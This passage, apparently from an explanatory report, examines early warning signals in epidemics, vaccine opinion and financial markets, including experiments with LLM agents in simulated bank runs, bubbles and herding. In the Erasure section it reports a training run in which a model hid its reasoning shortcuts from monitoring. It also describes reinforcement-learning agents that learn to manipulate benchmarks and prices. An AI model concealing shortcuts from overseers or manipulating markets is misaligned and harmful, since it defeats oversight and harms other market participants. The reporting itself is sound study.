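People may also react to the forecast itself. Record and Pershing (2020), in *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, simulated a population that adjusts its contacts to the predicted peak. The peak fell by about 8% when people reacted to current infections and by about 12% when they reacted to the forecast, because they started sooner. Exaggerated forecasts lowered the peak further and reassuring ones raised it, but the forecast made little difference if people adjusted very slowly. The directions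 of these effects follow from the assumption that people take more care when the forecast is worse, and the percentages apply only to the values chosen for the simulation.

A successful warning of this kind will look like a mistake. Suppose a forecaster predicts a peak of 1,000 deaths a day, people stay at home, and the peak is 300. Critics may say the forecaster exaggerated, and the death toll alone cannot show whether they are right. A fairer test is to rerun the model with the contacts people actually had. A result of about 300 would mean that only the model's assumption about behaviour was wrong, while a result of 800 would mean that people's caution explains little of the error.

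In March 2020, a team at Imperial College London projected that millions of people would die in Britain and the United States without social distancing. Both governments then acted, and far fewer people died in the months that followed. The projection described what would happen if nobody changed their behaviour, so the lower death toll doesn't refute it. It is harder to say how much the projection itself contributed, because, as Record and Pershing note, signs of the epidemic were already widespread when the governments acted.

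### Scenarios in place of forecasts

Epidemiologists often avoid the problem by publishing scenarios, each giving the expected result if people or governments act in a certain way. In the spring of 2021, for example, six teams in the American COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub projected the next six months under four scenarios, which combined high or low vaccination with stronger or weaker precautions. A government can use such reports to compare policies without first predicting which one it will choose.

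The projections showed cases falling sharply by July, but cases rose that summer as the more contagious Delta variant spread. None of the four scenarios allowed for such a variant, so they covered uncertainty about human choices better than uncertainty about the virus.

A scenario labelled "no restrictions" usually assumes that people will carry on as normal while deaths climb, but Goolsbee and Syverson's results suggest that many would stay at home anyway. Such voluntary caution can also make a conditional forecast wrong. Modellers could define their scenarios by how often people meet, but governments have less direct control over that than over the orders they issue. A more useful "no restrictions" scenario would include an estimate of how cautious people would be without an order.

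### Looking for slow recovery between waves

An epidemic also has a threshold at which critical slowing down should appear. Let R be the number of people whom each case infects under current conditions. If R is below 1, outbreaks started by travellers die out, and if it is above 1, cases multiply. When people stay infectious for ten days on average, a small surge in cases shrinks at the rate

λ = (1 − R) / 10 per day

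Half of the surge is gone after 14 days when R is 0.5, but only after 69 days when R is 0.9. The surge fades more slowly as R approaches 1, so autocorrelation and variance should rise.

Dablander, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2022), in *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave*, looked for early warning signals in 27 European countries between the first two waves of 2020. They calculated ten indicators for each country, most of which should have risen. No more than three rose significantly in any country, and in 18 countries more indicators fell than rose.

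Their explanation is that R began to rise before the first wave had ended, so the indicators mostly reflected the end of that wave. In simulations, variance and autocorrelation gave a clear warning of the second wave if R had stayed at 0.5 for 200 days, but both fell at first if it had stayed there for only 50. A long quiet period is unlikely because people relax their precautions as cases fall. The signal is missing here because the system never settles, whereas a good controller hides it by keeping the system steady.

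Two other studies are more favourable. In *Performance of early warning signals for disease re-emergence*, Proverbio, Kemp and colleagues (2022) sorted ten countries and regions by whether they met the theory's assumptions, mainly that R rises slowly and random fluctuations follow a bell curve. In the six that came closest, rising variance identified an approaching wave about 70% of the time in a test where guessing scores 50%. Autocorrelation did little better than guessing. In the other four, variance usually fell. The longest warning was five days, in Luxembourg, which was testing more than a tenth of its population every week.

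This supports the theory more than it helps a health agency. Proverbio and colleagues sorted the countries using data from the whole period, but an agency would have to judge in advance whether R would rise slowly. The researchers also counted signals as correct if they came up to five days after the threshold.

O'Brien and Clements (2021), in *Early warning signal reliability varies with COVID-19 waves*, combined variance, autocorrelation and skewness (how lopsided the data are) into one indicator. It missed about 28% of the waves in their sample of countries, compared with 53% for autocorrelation alone. On average it gave about two weeks' warning of the first two waves but came five days late for the third. In Britain it missed the first wave, preceded the second by 48 days and came ten days after the start of the third.

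These results may overstate how well the indicator works. The researchers used raw case counts, whose variance rises as soon as cases do, so some warnings may have detected a wave that had already begun. A signal 48 days before a wave could also be a false alarm that happened to precede it. The study reports how many waves the indicator missed but not how many of its alarms were false.

Slowing down may be easier to detect in diseases that return over years. In the first test on real data, Harris, Hay and Drake (2020), *Early warning signals of malaria resurgence in Kericho, Kenya*, found that variance and autocorrelation rose before malaria came back. The study covered only one place, but malaria had more time to settle between changes than COVID-19 did.

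### Vaccine opinion before a measles outbreak

Opinions about vaccines also tend to change over years. Pananos, Bury and colleagues (2017), in *Critical dynamics in population vaccinating behavior*, describe them with an equation much like the one for forest conservation:

rate of change of x = κ × x × (1 − x) × (I − ω + n(2x − 1))

Here x is the share of people who favour vaccination, I is the share infected, and ω is how risky the vaccine seems compared with the disease. n is the strength of social pressure to agree with the majority, and κ is how fast people learn from one another. When nearly everyone favours the vaccine and the disease is absent, a small group of doubters shrinks at rate κ(n − ω). If n is 1 and ω rises from 0.5 to 0.9, this rate falls by 80%, so opinion recovers more slowly from each scare. Once ω exceeds n, support collapses.

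Pananos and colleagues looked for this slowing in tweets and Google searches about measles before and after an outbreak that began at Disneyland in California in late 2014. The share of Californian children who were vaccinated when they started school had been falling since 2010. Variance, autocorrelation and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) all began to rise in Californian pro-vaccine tweets several years before the outbreak and fell after it. Vaccination also began to recover before California tightened its rules on exemptions. In the model, people who see an outbreak come to fear the disease more than the vaccine, which moves the population away from the tipping point.

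The other data were less consistent. For tweets against the vaccine, autocorrelation rose before the outbreak in only one of three data sets. In weekly data on favourable tweets, it either fell or showed no trend. Even in the model, only about two-thirds of simulated runs had the expected rise and fall.

The evidence also comes from only one outbreak. Support for the vaccine did not collapse, so nobody can check how close it came. Variance may have fallen afterwards simply because people stopped tweeting about Disneyland. A stronger test would compare many states, including some where vaccination stayed high throughout.

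### When low figures make people careless

A reassuring figure can also defeat itself. In *Statistical challenges and opportunities in modelling coupled behaviour-disease dynamics of vaccine refusal*, Bauch describes the hypothesis that people become complacent when a disease is rare, so fewer get vaccinated and the disease returns. Taiwan was an example during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to *Utilizing Internet Search Volume to Monitor Stages of Change in Vaccine Hesitancy*, very few people there sought vaccination in the first month of the campaign, although there were enough doses, and interest grew only when local outbreaks began.

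Interest in measles followed a similar course in Canada in early 2025. *Analyzing Public Google Search Interest in Measles Within Canada* reports a slight increase in searches on 13 January, when there were 10 confirmed cases, and a significant rise in web searches on 27 February, when there were 102. This is weaker evidence than the Taiwanese vaccination figures, because people can search for a disease without getting vaccinated against it.

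Vaccination could also lead people to relax other precautions, such as wearing masks. Li, Gozzi and Perra (2025), in *Estimating behavioural relaxation induced by COVID-19 vaccines*, note that surveys have produced conflicting evidence on whether this happened and that earlier models of it had not been checked against data.

Complacency about vaccines is especially hard to see in case counts because its effects build up slowly. Measles has an R₀ of about 15, so outbreaks die out only if at least 93% of people are immune (1 − 1/15). Suppose a school has twelve year groups, each with 97% immunity, and vaccination among new pupils drops to 85%. Each year a group with 85% replaces one with 97%, so immunity across the school falls by one percentage point a year and reaches the threshold after four years. There may be no cases in that time, although the school's vaccination records would show the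 drop in the first year.

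## How AI agents behave in simulated bank runs and markets

In the cases so far, people read the warnings. Researchers have now replaced depositors and traders with LLM agents in simulations, for two reasons. Some want a cheap substitute for human subjects, so that they can repeat a bank run hundreds of times. Others want to know what will happen when AI agents themselves move deposits and trade. An experiment can succeed for one purpose and fail for the other, because agents that stay calm where people panic are poor substitutes for people but would be good news if they managed the money.

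### Fifteen depositors and one bank

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, built a set of simulated games called FRAIL. In one, based on Diamond and Dybvig's bank-run model, fifteen LLM agents hold deposits totaling 15. The bank has 1.125 in cash and 15.075 in long-term assets, which pay 1.131 per unit at the end but only 0.85 if the bank sells them early. Depositors receive 1 if they withdraw, or 1.114 if they stay for all twelve rounds and the bank survives.

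In each round, the agents see the bank's cash, assets and remaining deposits, and the share of deposits withdrawn in the last round. These figures are one round out of date. The agents cannot talk to one another, and each gives a probability of withdrawing. The program then uses that probability to decide at random whether the agent withdraws.

The bank becomes insolvent once withdrawals pass 8.48, or about 57% of deposits. Anyone still waiting at that point gets about 0.84. A depositor who had to choose once and for all should stay only if they thought the bank had more than a 59% chance of surviving, so withdrawing is a reasonable response to a serious scare.

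Across five runs with each of seven models, the bank failed in 27 of 35 runs (77%). In another version, agents could form a coalition. Joining locked a member's money in the bank, and leaving took three rounds' notice. Members could see one another's balances and vote to announce their total to outsiders. With coalitions, the bank failed in 9 of 35 runs (26%), and withdrawals fell from 54% of deposits to 18%.

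| Model | Bank survived, no coalition | Bank survived, coalition | Borrower repaid, no coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

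The last column comes from a second game, in which eight creditors decide in turn whether to renew their loans to a borrower. DeepSeek's agents saved every bank but bankrupted every borrower, so a model whose agents avoid a run in one game may not avoid one in another. All nine bank failures with coalitions came from the two GPT models. Five runs is a small sample, so a model with no successes could still have a true success rate as high as 43%.

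The coalition worked partly by limiting how much depositors could withdraw. As long as 6.52 of the 15 units stay locked in, the other depositors cannot withdraw enough to make the bank insolvent. Agents locked in an average of 6.35 units in the first round, and the total later reached 11.9. Depositors who had not joined were also somewhat reassured. Their average probability of withdrawing stayed near 20%, whereas the average rose towards 53% when there was no coalition. Agents in the coalition version could also get more recent information, so the experiment does not separate the effects of the lock and the information.

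Paying depositors to stay was less effective, and the bank still failed in 16 of 35 runs. Fu and colleagues attribute this partly to the bank's debts, which grow with each promised payment.

Asking for a probability in every round also makes failure more likely than the answers suggest. An agent that answers 7% every round has a 58% chance of withdrawing at some point in twelve rounds. If all fifteen agents did this, the average outcome would be just past insolvency. The prompt did not give the number of rounds, so the agents could not allow for this. The climb towards 53% shows that many agents became strongly inclined to withdraw, but some of the early withdrawals may have come from agents that gave a small probability each round as a hedge.

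### Depositors who read one another's posts

*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) simulates depositors who can communicate. The simulation has three banks: one like SVB, one like First Republic (a California bank that failed seven weeks after SVB), and a safer regional bank. Each has 50 depositors, played by GPT-4.1 mini. They see their bank's finances, the share of depositors who withdrew in the last round, and short posts their contacts wrote in that round. Twitter data from March 2023 determined the shape of the social network.

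Depositors also see a number described as the bank's probability of default. This is a warning indicator that responds to its own readers:

new probability = old probability + 0.15 × w − 0.01 × (1 − w)

Here w is the share who withdrew. If 20% withdraw, the probability rises by 2.2 percentage points, and everyone sees the higher figure in the next round. The probability rises whenever more than about 6% withdraw, even if nothing else about the bank has changed.

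In the one full LLM run the paper reports in detail, the SVB-like bank failed after losing 30% of its deposits and the First Republic-like bank after losing 40%, while the regional bank lost 6% and survived. This matches the order of events in 2023, but the researchers had built much of that order into the simulation. They scripted the rise in SVB's default probability and programmed SVB to close once withdrawals passed 25% and First Republic once they passed 35%. The paper also gives withdrawal rates of 81% for uninsured depositors and 35% for insured ones. These rates must measure something other than money withdrawn, such as attempts to withdraw, because no mixture of the two can average 30%.

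Rajan and Ruaño then ran 4,900 simulations with different settings. The most important setting was the spillover rate, which controls how strongly bad news about SVB reaches First Republic's depositors. They report a sharp change near 0.10, with First Republic usually surviving below that rate and usually failing above it. With the network settings based on Twitter, the bank failed in 65% of runs at a rate of zero and in 85% at 0.30. But at 0.15 it failed in only 35% to 55% of runs across the settings they tried, which is hard to reconcile with a threshold at 0.10. The sharp change may instead occur between 0.15 and 0.30.

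The threshold may also have little to do with language models. The paper describes the 4,900 simulations separately from its full LLM runs, so it is unclear how many used an LLM. When depositors followed a simple formula instead, the threshold appeared in the same place. Rajan and Ruaño conclude that the network and the bank's rules produce it. The match supports their theory of contagion but makes the result weak evidence about AI agents.

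The two bank-run experiments are not fully independent, because both test variants of one unusually fragile bank. In FRAIL, the ratios of cash and long-term assets to deposits, the early-sale price and the final payments all match the figures that Rajan and Ruaño calculated for SVB. Fu and colleagues also tried a stronger bank with four of the models, but it survived only 3 of 20 runs without a coalition.

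### Traders who know what a share is worth

AI agents behaved more calmly in early market experiments. In *LLM Trading* (2025), Henning, Ojha and colleagues copied a laboratory market in which people often produce bubbles. Each trader starts with 100 units of cash and 4 shares. Each period, cash earns 5% and each share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability. After 30 periods, the experimenters buy back every share for 14. A share is worth 14 throughout, because its average dividend of 0.7 is 5% of 14.

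Each of six models traded in three markets, with 20 copies of the same model as the traders. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the price was typically within 1 unit of the true value of 14. GPT-3.5 did worst, with a typical error of about 5. In 19 markets with human traders, the average price was typically off by about 21. When four copies of each model traded together, the price stayed near the true value in two markets, but the third had a bubble that was smaller than the usual one among human traders.

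*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) used almost the same market, with 20 periods and 14 models, but found less calm trading. GPT-4o's typical error was about 5, compared with 0.9 in the other study, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was about 4, compared with 0.7, although the prompt stated that the share was always worth 14. Llama 3.1 produced errors of nearly 11, while the later Llama 3.3 priced the share almost perfectly. Because two similar set-ups produced such different results for the same models, we can't conclude from either how calm "LLM traders" are in general.

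The experiment's most relevant result is that the price tended to rise in the period after bids exceeded offers, as it does in the human version. The size of this gap, called excess demand, accounted on its own for about 12% of the variation in price changes. Efficient-market theory rules out such a pattern only if traders can see the gap, and these agents saw only their own records and past prices, volumes and dividends. The experiment therefore shows that excess demand predicts price changes when traders can't see it. Adding the gap to the agents' prompt would test whether it still does when they can.

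Ouyang and Sui also found that the agents' trades followed their forecasts closely. Human investors often say they expect prices to rise but don't trade on that expectation. A warning that changes an agent's forecast may therefore change its trades sooner and more fully than it would a person's.

### Forecasts that set the price

In Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, agents do not trade at all. Six agents forecast a share price for 50 periods, and their forecasts determine it:

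price now = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend, and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 63/1.05 = 60, which is both the fixed point and the share's fundamental value. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is 103/1.05, or about 98. That is only about 5% of the way back to 60, so the market does little to correct a mistake that everyone shares.

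Agents know the dividend and the interest rate but not the equation that sets the price. They earn up to 1,300 points a period for accurate price forecasts, and nothing if they miss by 7 or more. An agent that correctly forecasts the share's value can therefore earn nothing if the others forecast too high. Suppose the value is 60, and five agents keep forecasting 70 while one sticks to 60. The average forecast is 68.3, so the price is 67.9. The five miss by 2.1 and earn about 1,190 points each, while the sixth misses by 7.9 and earns nothing. High forecasts are strategic complements in this market, meaning an agent gains more from forecasting high when others do too.

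Saxena and colleagues first tested each of 15 models in markets made up only of its own copies. They counted a bubble if the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. Five of the six human groups in the original experiment had produced one. Four models (o3, o3-mini, OLMo-Think and Qwen3-14B) produced bubbles in every run, with average peak prices between about 810 and 950, and Qwen3-32B produced them in 40% of runs. Prices stayed at or very near 60 with GPT-5 Mini and two Gemini models. The other seven models also produced no bubbles, but most of their agents made systematically biased forecasts.

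Models of moderate ability produced bubbles most often. They could extrapolate an accelerating trend but did not work out the fundamental value. Qwen3-14B stopped producing bubbles when the researchers switched off its step-by-step reasoning.

Mixing the models made the outcome hard to predict. The researchers ran a market with six different models 50 times. Only two of the six produced bubbles when trading among their own copies. About half the mixed runs had a bubble. In 12% of the mixed runs, the bubble came only in the second half of the run, after 25 fairly quiet periods.

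In an experiment on how advanced models adapt, a single Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini agent joined five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both models began by forecasting 60, earned little, and switched to following the trend. The table shows how the first bubble changed.

| Sixth agent | Periods from start to peak | Periods for the price to halve after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Another Qwen3-14B | 6.6 | 8.6 |
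| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 9.2 | 9.2 |

Gemini tried to predict what the others would forecast and earned 536 points a period. GPT-5 Mini, which mixed trend-following with its original estimate and changed over more gradually, earned 320. The crash came faster with Gemini in the market, and the bubble grew more slowly with GPT-5 Mini, so the more profitable strategy was also the more destabilising one. A regulator who tested either model only among its own copies would have seen a price of about 60 throughout and missed this effect.

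### Popular songs and early leaders

A depositor or forecaster can have a good reason to follow the crowd. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents also follow it when they have nothing to gain. They repeated the Music Lab experiment, published in 2006 by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts, in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs and some could see how often others had downloaded each one.

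The new version used 48 computer-generated songs and 13 models. Each agent had an invented personality with favourite kinds of music. It looked at all the titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents chose without seeing anyone else's recommendations. Another 16 groups of 720 agents saw a running count of recommendations. Eight of these groups saw the titles in random order, and the other eight saw the most popular first.

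Hashemi and colleagues measured how far the counts moved each group's recommendations away from the independent ones. The distance averaged about nine times the human figure when titles were in random order and about four times when they were ranked by popularity. Small chance differences at the start had lasting effects. For all 13 models in the ranked version, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did. Human choices in the original experiment gradually moved back towards the better songs, but the agents were less able to correct themselves in this way.

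More capable models were less susceptible. In the ranked groups, the results for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 varied slightly less from group to group than the human results. The comparison with people is rough because people listened to the songs, while the agents only read the lyrics. Someone with less information may sensibly give more weight to other people's opinions.

Copies of one model have less reason than people do to treat each other's choices as evidence. 200 people who recommend a song have different tastes, but if 200 copies of one model recommend it, most of them may be repeating a judgement that the next copy would have reached alone. The count then looks like much stronger evidence than it is. The same applies to a withdrawal rate if most depositors use the same model.

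### Crowds in which it pays to differ

All these games reward or at least permit imitation. In a crowding problem, such as the choice between two roads, actions are strategic substitutes, meaning that each becomes less attractive as more people choose it. The same is true of planting decisions by wheat growers, who can defeat a price forecast by acting on it. Saxena and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by three members of their team, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could tell this kind of market from one in which high forecasts raise the price. But behaviour varied little from agent to agent.

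That lack of variety matters more with substitutes. Suppose the normal price is 60, and each point the average forecast is above 60 lowers the price by 0.95, while each point below raises it by the same amount. If every agent forecasts 70, the price is 50.5. If they all then forecast 50.5, the next price is 69, and the swings take dozens of rounds to die out. If half the agents always forecast 60 instead, and the rest start at 70 and then forecast the last price, the first price is about 55, the next is about 62, and the swings almost disappear within a few more rounds. A mixed population would steady this market, but mixing models in *Machine Spirits* sometimes let a minority start a bubble.

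### Effects of prompts and training data

Prompts can create the behaviour that an experiment is meant to discover. FRAIL reminds its depositors that heavy withdrawals may indicate higher risk. Rajan and Ruaño steer their agents more directly, with a prompt that describes "a possible bank run" and tells agents that they are more likely to withdraw if the default probability is high, their neighbours are worried or many people have just withdrawn. An agent that withdraws under these conditions may just be following instructions. Repeating the experiments without these lines would take few resources and would show how much the lines affect withdrawals.

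Ouyang and Sui varied the prompts they gave their trading agents. With the ordinary prompt, the average price appears to have been about 17, compared with a true value of 14. It rose to about 22 when the prompt encouraged agents to chase trends, and fell to about 15 when the prompt discouraged this and to 14.1 when it encouraged them to fear losses. Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require steadying instructions in commercial trading agents.

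This is good evidence that prompts affect bubbles, but it is weaker support for the proposal. The researchers gave the new instructions to every agent at once, and the prompt against trend-chasing told agents to focus on the share's constant value, which real traders do not know. In *Machine Spirits*, agents that traded on fundamental value earned little when the others followed trends, so a firm would have reason to drop the rule if its competitors ignored it.

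Another problem is that LLMs' training data includes material about bank runs, bubbles and some of these experiments. Saxena and colleagues showed each model the instructions and asked it to identify the study. Four models (o3, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1) recognised it, and Gemini sometimes referred to the pricing equation, which it had not been given. None of the four could report how high the human bubbles had gone. The models that recognised the study also behaved differently, since o3 always produced a bubble among its own copies and Gemini never did. Memory therefore cannot explain the whole pattern, but it may have helped Gemini outperform Qwen3-14B, which showed no sign of recognising the study.

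The bank-run experiments had no such check. Their prompts mention early asset sales, insolvency and withdrawals, which are common in accounts of failed banks. A model may continue that familiar story instead of calculating whether staying is worthwhile. Hashemi and colleagues reduced this problem by using new songs. A bank experiment could similarly present the same payoffs as a game about something else, such as sharing a water tank.

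### Substitutes for people, or depositors in their own right

Such memories are a defect for researchers who want substitutes for people, because the researchers cannot tell whether a model is predicting human behaviour or repeating a published result. The available comparisons with people are also discouraging. When Rajan and Ruaño checked GPT-4.1 mini against a laboratory bank-run game, its responses to greater danger moved in the right direction but varied less than people's did. Qwen3-14B came closest to the human results in *Machine Spirits*, yet its bubbles took 6.6 periods to peak and 8.6 to lose half their height, compared with 15.6 and 3.2 for human bubbles. A simulation with these agents would correctly produce a bubble but get its timing wrong, which is a serious fault in a test of early warnings.

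If AI agents will manage the deposits themselves, it matters less where their habits come from, because a model that picked up habits from reading about SVB will bring those habits to a real bank too. The agents then don't need to resemble people, but the experiment must resemble the job, and most of these experiments do so only loosely. FRAIL aims to study agents that act for clients, yet its prompt tells each agent that it is simulating the behaviour of a depositor. The answers may therefore reflect the model's prediction of what a nervous depositor would do. An agent in charge of a company's cash would have instructions from its owner, other sources of news and perhaps a duty to ask before moving millions.

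None of the six experiments put people and AI agents in the same market, although any real market will contain both for some time. A useful next step would be to run FRAIL's bank twice with the same models, once with the current prompt and once with instructions to manage a client's deposit, and then to replace some of the fifteen agents with people.

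## Would AI agents erase, imitate or amplify warning signatures?

The agents in these experiments reacted to withdrawals, prices and recommendation counts, but none saw a measure of critical slowing down. There are three rival hypotheses about how agents would affect this warning signal if they could read it. Agents might erase the signal by correcting every deviation, imitate it in a system with sound fundamentals, or amplify it by slowing recovery further in a system that is already weakening.

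### One system and three reactions

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from a real market. Suppose a shock pushes a price away from its normal level, and a fraction a of the deviation remains one period later. Agents who read the indicator change that fraction by b:

next deviation = (a + b) × current deviation + new shock

The term b is negative if agents counteract deviations and positive if they reinforce them. The lag-1 autocorrelation equals a + b as long as that sum is between −1 and 1. When the sum reaches 1, deviations stop dying out, and above 1 they grow, so the system tips.

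| Case | a | b | Autocorrelation | Autocorrelation without the agents' trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| Erasure | 0.6 to 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| Imitation | 0.6 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Amplification | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 to 1, then the system tips | 0.6 to 0.7 |

In the last row, the followers cause a collapse at a = 0.7, although without them the system would still be stable at 0.9.

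The last column suggests a test. If a deviation of 10 shrinks to 6 and the agents' trades account for 3 of the 4 points, it would have shrunk only to 9 without them, so a is 0.9. An analyst could estimate a by averaging over many periods, then compare it with the raw autocorrelation. The analyst would need to know which orders came from AI agents and how far each one moved the price. Lucas's objection applies here too, because other traders might have behaved differently without the agents.

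### Erasure

If b is fixed at −0.3, the reading still rises by 0.3, so someone who had watched since the agents arrived might notice the increase. But it ends at 0.6, the healthy level before they came. If the agents instead arrive gradually, so that b falls from 0 to −0.3 while a rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the reading stays at 0.6.

Like the adaptive controller described earlier, agents can hold a system together after it has passed its own tipping point. If a is 1.1 and b is −0.3, the autocorrelation is 0.8 and deviations still fade. If the agents then stop trading, each deviation grows by 10% a period and is 2.6 times as large after ten periods. An outage at a model provider might stop all the agents that run on its model at once. Before such an outage, the best clue would be the agents' control effort, if it is recorded.

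Similarly, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) conclude in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* that AI will reduce day-to-day volatility in financial markets but make extreme losses more likely. This conclusion comes from a theoretical model, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show that agents are already hiding anything.

Training can also remove a readable sign of trouble without reducing the trouble itself. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that penalised shortcuts in a model's written reasoning. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

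### Imitation: a false alarm or a true reading?

In the imitation case, the fundamentals stay the same while more agents follow deviations. The higher autocorrelation is a false alarm if a supervisor takes it to mean that banks' assets have got worse, but it correctly shows that recovery has slowed. After five periods, a deviation of 10 shrinks to 0.8 when the autocorrelation is 0.6, but only to 5.9 when it is 0.9. If the number of followers grows until b reaches 0.4, the system tips even though its fundamentals have not changed, much as a run can destroy a solvent bank.

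It therefore makes sense to treat the reading as a true warning about the whole system, including its agents. A supervisor could then use the estimate of a to help choose a remedy. More capital might help if a has risen, while limits on the agents' trading would make more sense if only b has risen.

A reading is false in a stronger sense if someone distorts the number without changing how quickly the system recovers from shocks. Suppose a published price is the sum of a true price with an autocorrelation of 0.6 and an unrelated, slow-changing distortion with an autocorrelation of 0.98. If the two have equal variance, the published series has an autocorrelation of 0.79. An analyst could detect the distortion by measuring how quickly the true price recovers from a known shock, such as a large sale announced in advance.

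Agents can learn to distort a number when they profit from doing so. Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019), in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, simulated a market with ten ordinary traders and one manipulator. The ordinary traders estimated the value of an asset and added random margins to their prices. The benchmark was the volume-weighted average price of all trades, and the manipulator held outside contracts that gained or lost 40 for each point the benchmark moved.

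The manipulator could shift its offers by 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 points in markets where the asset was worth 100,000 on average. In each type of market, Shearer and colleagues found an equilibrium where the manipulator chose 2,500. The largest shift was presumably less profitable because it led to bigger trading losses.

*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) added manipulators trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn the most. The manipulator lost money on its trades but gained more from its contracts, at the expense of outsiders with contracts on the other side. In the 2019 version, the ordinary traders also gained because the manipulator traded with them at favorable prices, so the people best placed to notice manipulation may have little reason to complain.

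This is good evidence that moving a benchmark can be profitable and that an agent can learn to do it, but it supports only half of the imitation hypothesis. The benchmark was a price, not a measure of recovery, and nobody in the simulation took it as a sign of danger.

An agent may be able to profit from manipulation without contracts on a benchmark. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, show that manipulation can be profitable when a trade's lasting effect on the price is not proportional to its size. Suppose each purchase of one share raises the price by 1, but a sale of four shares at once lowers it by only 2. Starting from a price of 100, a trader buys four shares one at a time, taking the price to 104, then sells them together, taking it to 102. If each trade happens halfway between the prices before and after it,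 the shares cost 408 in total and sell for 412. An agent rewarded only for trading profit could learn to repeat this pattern, and an observer would see the price keep drifting in one direction for no fundamental reason.

### Amplification by shared models

Danielsson and Uthemann mainly argue that AI amplifies the danger from existing weaknesses, such as high borrowing and scarce cash, because AI agents process information well, learn from the same data, act quickly and gain by acting before others do. In their model, the more investors use AI, the stronger the fundamentals have to be to prevent a run. If AI raised the threshold in the earlier bank example from 115 to 125, a bank with loans worth 120 could fail in a run, although it owed only 100.

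Shared models can also make a market look calm until everyone sells. Suppose each of 100 agents sells on 10% of days. If they decide independently, about ten sell on a typical day, and more than 30 almost never do. If they all run the same model on the same data, nobody sells on 90% of days and all 100 sell on the other 10%. The average number of sellers is ten in both cases. Someone who watched the second group for a week without sales would see no sign that all 100 could sell on the same day.

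Even agents trying to steady a market can destabilize it if they all respond at once. Suppose a is 0.9 and each agent trades enough to remove a fifth of the original deviation, without accounting for the others' trades. The table shows the effect of adding more agents.

| Agents | Autocorrelation | What the price does after a shock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | Returns slowly |
| 4 | 0.1 | Returns almost at once |
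| 9 | −0.9 | Swings from side to side and settles slowly |
| 10 | No stable value | Swings more and more widely |

An analyst who expects autocorrelation to rise towards 1 before a collapse would see it fall and conclude that the market was getting safer. Variance would give a better warning, because it is as high with nine agents as with none. This tipping point appears when autocorrelation approaches −1, unlike the fold that most early-warning research assumes.

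Official bodies have similar concerns about shared models. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators for the G20 countries, consulted on how banks should adopt AI. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the board warned that relying on a few providers and on shared models and data could make institutions behave alike and worsen herding in a downturn. The FSB has since settled on 12 sound practices for financial institutions. World Commerce Review's *AI and systemic risk* summarises a 2025 report by scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which looks for market failures behind such risks. One is probably that a bank choosing the most popular model doesn't bear the cost of making the whole system more uniform.

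Regulators consider the mechanisms described in these warnings plausible but have little data to test them. In October 2025, the FSB said that authorities were at an early stage of tracking AI's risks to the financial system and had significant gaps in their understanding, according to The Star's *AI's growth leaves financial regulators struggling to catch up* (2025). Testing the three hypotheses requires separating the agents' trades from everyone else's, which a supervisor can't do without knowing which firms use which models.

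### Would different agents cancel each other out?

The main argument against amplification is that agents may respond differently to deviations. If half follow deviations and half lean against them with equal force, the two groups cancel out and b is zero. Danielsson and Uthemann also think traders with different views absorb shocks, because some will buy when others sell.

This protection weakens as the fundamentals do. Suppose b is 0.3 if all the agents are followers and −0.3 if none are. When a is 0.7, the system tips only if every agent is a follower. When a is 0.8, it tips if five-sixths are followers, and when a is 0.9, two-thirds are enough. A mix of agents that looks safe in a healthy market may therefore tip a weak one, even if no agent changes its behaviour.

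It is also unclear how much AI agents will differ from one another. Danielsson (2026) argues in the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* that most institutions will probably end up using the same few models, and that people are more varied and therefore more stabilising. But people also copied one another into portfolio insurance before the 1987 crash, so AI should be compared with the traders it would actually replace.

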